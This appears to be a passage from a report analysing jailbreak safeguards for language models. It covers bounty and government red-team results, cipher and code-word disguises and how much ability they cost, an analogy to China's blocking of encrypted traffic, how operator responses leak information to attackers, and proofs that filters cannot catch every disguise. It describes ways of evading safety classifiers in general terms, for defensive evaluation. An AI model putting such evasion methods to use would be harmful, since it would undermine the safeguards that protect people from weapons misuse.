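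The tests found few vulnerabilities, so the improvement is less certain than it appears from the rates. If the production system had been as easy to break as the oldest one, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. Combining the three newer systems, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, lowers that figure to about 4%. Both estimates treat the attempts as independent, although testers often submit many versions of the same attack. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the guarded model matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection.

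Anthropic said that no tester in the last test had yet found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. The usual definition requires a jailbreak to work on only most questions in a domain. The one attack that succeeded against the production system worked on at least six of the eight, so it would count as universal under that definition.

Participants in the bounty program had found no attack that made the third system answer every question as fully as an unguarded model would. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. This is a further reason for caution, because some attackers will be more skilled than the people who join a bounty program.

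### Later tests

The UK's AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse increased 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

Automation has since reduced that time for some systems. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In April, according to CNAS, the institute's testers broke OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. They also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. These results concern safeguards in general, and it is unclear from the summary whether the attacks used encoded text.

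*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares fixed disguises with attacks that adapt. In roughly 50,000 attempts on each model, fixed disguises succeeded 0.17% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5, while methods that revised each attack based on the model's replies accounted for most of the successes. An operator who tests a filter only on a fixed set of ciphers could therefore badly overestimate how well it protects the model.

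The same applies to patches. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its new cybersecurity classifier covers only a technique the company already knew about, the one behind the June suspension, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against a new technique.

Outsiders also disagree with companies about what counts as a successful attack. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, but Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak. Government testing helps settle such disputes, but it is voluntary. In September, Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had for the first time released a model without sending it to the institute.

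### What a disguise costs the attacker

Even if attackers switch to disguises that are not flagged, a defender can argue that they will get worse answers. A model that has to decode a request, think about it and disguise the answer has more chances to make mistakes. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability the jailbreak tax.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell with two disguises that split up the request and obscured the answer. On the hardest part of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the model normally answered 74.2% correctly. Its score fell to 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other. Guessing would score about 25% because the questions have four options, so the first disguise removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

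The difference between the two disguises matters more than their average because an attacker can choose which one to use. Suppose nine disguises make a model nearly useless and a tenth reduces its ability by only 5%. The average loss is large, but an attacker who knows about the tenth disguise can keep 95% of the model's ability. Cunningham and colleagues found the variation worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that preserve more of the model's ability.

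By the same reasoning, an imperfect detector can help. Suppose three disguises reduce the model's ability by 2%, 10% and 40%. If the detector blocks the first two, attackers can still get through with the third, but they get much worse answers. A detector that blocked only the third would achieve almost nothing, even if it caught more attempts in a test, because attackers could still use the 2% disguise.

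Neither disguise in this experiment used code words that can be understood only with the prompt. Code words could well reduce answer quality less than ciphers do, because the model keeps writing ordinary sentences and replaces only a few terms. If so, attackers who switch from ciphers to code words to avoid a detector might get better answers, so an operator needs a check that can recognize the code words.

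### Stronger models lose less

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested their 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology questions. They tried ten ways of prompting the model for each jailbreak and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker might. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, lost 7.7% when allowed to think as long as possible.

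Much of the difference came from decoding. The researchers found in transcripts from three models that accuracy rose with success at reading the cipher. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. This is a serious problem for an operator that guards a large model with a small one, as Anthropic does with its production classifier built on Haiku 4.5. The ciphers that barely reduce the large model's accuracy may be ones the small model can't read.

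Training the classifier to block ciphers regardless of content reduces that problem. When Zhu and colleagues tried the jailbreaks on 25 harmful biology questions, Anthropic's current classifier stopped most of the jailbreaks almost every time. A few complex ciphers got past it on 52% to 92% of tries, but the model lost about a third of its ability when using them. The best automated attack got past it at least 92% of the time and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%. An attacker with the skill to build such an attack could therefore get past the classifier while losing much less of the model's ability than with those ciphers.

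The loss also depends on the task. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed mostly recall. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 worked through a longer task by itself, the average loss from some of the jailbreaks was 40%. Someone who needs a model to plan and carry out a project would lose more than someone who wants a single fact. But all the tests used Claude models and harmless questions, so the figures for dangerous requests could differ. Zhu and colleagues recommend that companies not count on this loss when they argue that a model is safe to release.

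This result strengthens the case for fallback when the replacement model is much weaker. A cipher further reduces that model's already limited ability, and the model may not be able to read the message at all. The advantage is smaller with a replacement such as Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, which are newer than Opus 4.6 and probably decode at least as well.

### China's blocking of traffic that looked random

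China's internet censorship is a well-documented example of how people react to a detector in use. Some tools for getting around censorship, including obfs4, encrypt every byte they send so that nothing identifies the tool. Ordinary connections usually begin with something regular or readable, even when the rest is encrypted, so a connection that looks random from the first byte stands out.

On November 6, 2021, users in China began reporting that their servers had stopped working. In *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023) worked out why by sending specially made data between computers in China and the United States and recording which connections failed. They found that the censor exempted traffic that looked ordinary and blocked the rest.

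A connection was exempt if its first packet matched a common web protocol or contained enough readable characters, for instance in its first six bytes. It was also exempt if the packet had too many or too few ones to look random. A byte has eight binary digits, so random data averages four ones per byte, and the censor treated averages between 3.4 and 4.6 as suspicious. Like the characters-per-token filter, these rules are quick to apply and don't require decrypting the message.

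To estimate the false alarms, Wu and colleagues applied the rules to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder, without blocking any. The rules would have blocked about 0.6%. Because so few connections come from tools like these, most of those blocked would have been false alarms.

The censor seems to have reduced the damage by blocking only about 26% of the matching connections, apparently at random, and by applying the rules only to certain ranges of internet addresses. Of the 5.5 million addresses the researchers tested, 98% were unaffected. The rest belonged mainly to companies that rent servers to individuals, and people often host such tools on these servers. Within the affected ranges, blocking a random 26% of matches would reduce a false alarm rate of 0.6% to about 0.16%.

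Random blocking affects frequent users much more than occasional ones. A single suspicious connection has a 74% chance of getting through, but the chance that ten in a row get through is about 5% (0.74^10). After each block, the censor also cut off that user's connections to the same server and port for three minutes.

An AI provider could refuse a random quarter of flagged messages. Most honest users with one odd file would get an answer, while a spammer who sent thousands of encoded requests would be refused hundreds of times. But someone who needed only one dangerous answer would usually get it on the first try, so this would be a poor policy for requests about weapons.

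Tool developers adapted quickly once they understood the rules. On January 13, 2022, Wu and colleagues shared a method that made the start of a connection look like exempt traffic, and developers of three tools had added it by the next day. In October, some tools began using another method, which changed the balance of ones and zeros in the data and lengthened it by at most 17.6%. Both methods still worked in February 2023, although the researchers had considered the first a stopgap that the censor could easily block.

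Wu and colleagues found the blocking still active on March 7, 2023, but it had stopped by March 15. Nobody outside the censorship system knows why. Wu and colleagues note that the blocking began two days before a major Communist Party meeting and ended two days after the close of the legislative session that re-elected Xi Jinping as president, so politics may have mattered as much as users' adaptation. In October 2022, the censor had also started blocking tools based on TLS, the encryption that ordinary secure websites use, so it was no longer looking only for traffic that resembled nothing else.

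This history suggests that an obfuscation filter with fixed, discoverable rules may soon catch mostly people who don't know the rules. But AI providers have some advantages over the censor. The censor sat between two cooperating computers, and the receiving program could remove the disguise perfectly. In an attack on a language model, the receiver is the guarded model, which may misread the disguise or refuse the request. The operator also controls that model and can examine its activations, whereas the censor couldn't look inside the receiving computer. Finally, one software update helped millions of people in China, but anyone who publishes a jailbreak also shows the operator what to block.

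### What attackers learn from each response

Attackers adapt faster when they can tell which attempts came closest to working. Anthropic gave the government testers access to its classifier scores, and they used the scores to refine their attacks. If a change in wording lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.80, an attacker who can see the scores knows the change helped, which is much more than they would learn from two refusals.

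Keeping the scores secret is sensible but doesn't solve the problem, because the automated method from February can, according to CNAS, refine an attack using only the model's visible responses. The method needs many attempts, so how the operator responds to flagged text affects what the attacker learns from each attempt and how many attempts they can make.

| Response | What the sender learns immediately | What the sender receives |
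|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The safeguards blocked this version | Nothing |
| Escalation | Only the final decision | An answer if the reviewer clears the request |
| Fallback | A classifier triggered and another model took over | A weaker answer |
| Asking for plain text | The system objected to the encoding | Nothing until they resend |
| Letting it through and watching the account | Nothing about the flag | A full answer |

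Escalating flagged requests to a reviewer makes it harder for attackers to learn which disguises are flagged. When the reviewer clears a request, the sender gets an ordinary answer, so an attacker sees only the combined decision of the detector and the reviewer, apart from any noticeable delay. If the system refused at the first flag, an attacker could test the obfuscation filter directly with harmless encoded text, without risking a message that would justify a ban.

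Fallback reveals more on Anthropic's API, where Anthropic names the model that answered and usually the category that triggered the switch. But later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the weaker model, so the sender learns nothing new from them about the stronger model's classifier, which slows repeated testing a little. Silent limits would reveal less, but Anthropic dropped its hidden limits on AI research in June after users objected.

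Asking for plain text reveals that the encoding caused the problem, but an honest user needs to know that. An attacker might respond by disguising the message as readable text. An ordinary classifier can read that text, although it may still miss the code hidden in it.

Watching the account gives the attacker the least information about the detector, but only because the attacker still receives the answer. The attacker also knows that the disguise worked on the guarded model. After a later ban, the attacker can tell that something went wrong but not which message caused it, and an attacker with many accounts can continue from another one.

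An operator can also make the feedback less reliable. The Chinese censor blocked only some matching connections, so Wu and colleagues had to send the same data up to 25 times to tell whether the rules covered it. Random decisions by an AI provider would slow attackers in the same way, but they would also let some harmful requests through and confuse honest users, who would see the same file accepted one day and refused the next.

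### Charging for blocked requests

Charging for each attempt may discourage attackers who need thousands of them. For this reason, as of September 2026, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything.

Blocked requests that don't fit a named category are free at that stage. No category covers encoded text, so a refusal based only on the text's form would presumably be free too. Every blocked request still counts toward the customer's usage limits, which slows down anyone who sends many.

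The charge is probably too small to stop a well-funded attacker. Testers of the production system made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. At a hypothetical one cent per blocked attempt, that search would cost about $2,000. That might discourage a hobbyist, but a criminal group or a government could easily pay it. Longer prompts or a more expensive model would raise the total, but an attacker could also need far fewer attempts than the testers did.

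A few cents matter less to an honest user than the interruption, but paying for the operator's mistake may still seem unfair. The charge could become much larger if an honest user's automated program kept resending a blocked file. If it sent the file 10,000 times overnight, the user would owe $100 at the same price.

### Theoretical limits on filters

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) prove in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can catch every disguise by judging only the meaning of a model's answers. They assume that the model can rewrite its answer by any reversible rule the user gives it, that the user may know a rule the filter doesn't, and that an encoded answer is as harmful as the original if the user can decode it.

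Suppose a filter permits some answers and forbids others. A user could give the model a rule for replacing a forbidden answer with a permitted one. The filter would then receive the same text whether the answer was literal or stood for the forbidden one. Any permitted answer could be used this way, so a filter can block every possible disguise only by blocking every answer, and the only other consistent policy is to permit them all.

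Actual systems don't fully meet these assumptions. Models make mistakes when they apply complicated rules, though Glukhov and colleagues note that a model able to run code could avoid many of these mistakes. The rule may also be available to the filter, because the user often has to explain it in the conversation. A filter can use that explanation only if it sees the conversation as well as the answer, as an exchange classifier does. The proof is about catching every possible disguise, so it doesn't rule out a filter that catches nearly all the disguises attackers use.

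Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that works without encoding. The attacker asks for several harmless parts in separate conversations and combines them into something harmful. Even a filter that interpreted every message correctly could approve each part. The researchers therefore recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, by controlling who has access and monitoring what users do. This supports vetting users and watching accounts, but neither guarantees that an operator will notice the connection between the parts.

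In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that harmful prompts can be made indistinguishable from innocent ones to any filter much faster than the model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of computing to solve. Such a filter would not flag these prompts as obfuscated. In theory, attackers could therefore keep shifting toward ordinary-looking text until a fast filter had nothing left to detect.

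If the attacker and the model share a secret key, a filter can fail even if it runs longer than the model, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for answers. For any model, there could be another whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter runs longer than the model, so it limits slow reviewers as well as fast detectors.

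But these proofs show only that such models can exist. Ball and colleagues built the models for the proofs and acknowledge that the models' behavior is contrived. The result for answers also relies on a specially constructed standard of harm. The proofs don't show that Claude or GPT-6 behaves this way, or how often a real attacker would succeed.

The proofs also concern filters that work from outside the model, without using its weights or internal activations. They do not rule out that a probe, which reads those activations, could detect a harmful request that no outside filter can.
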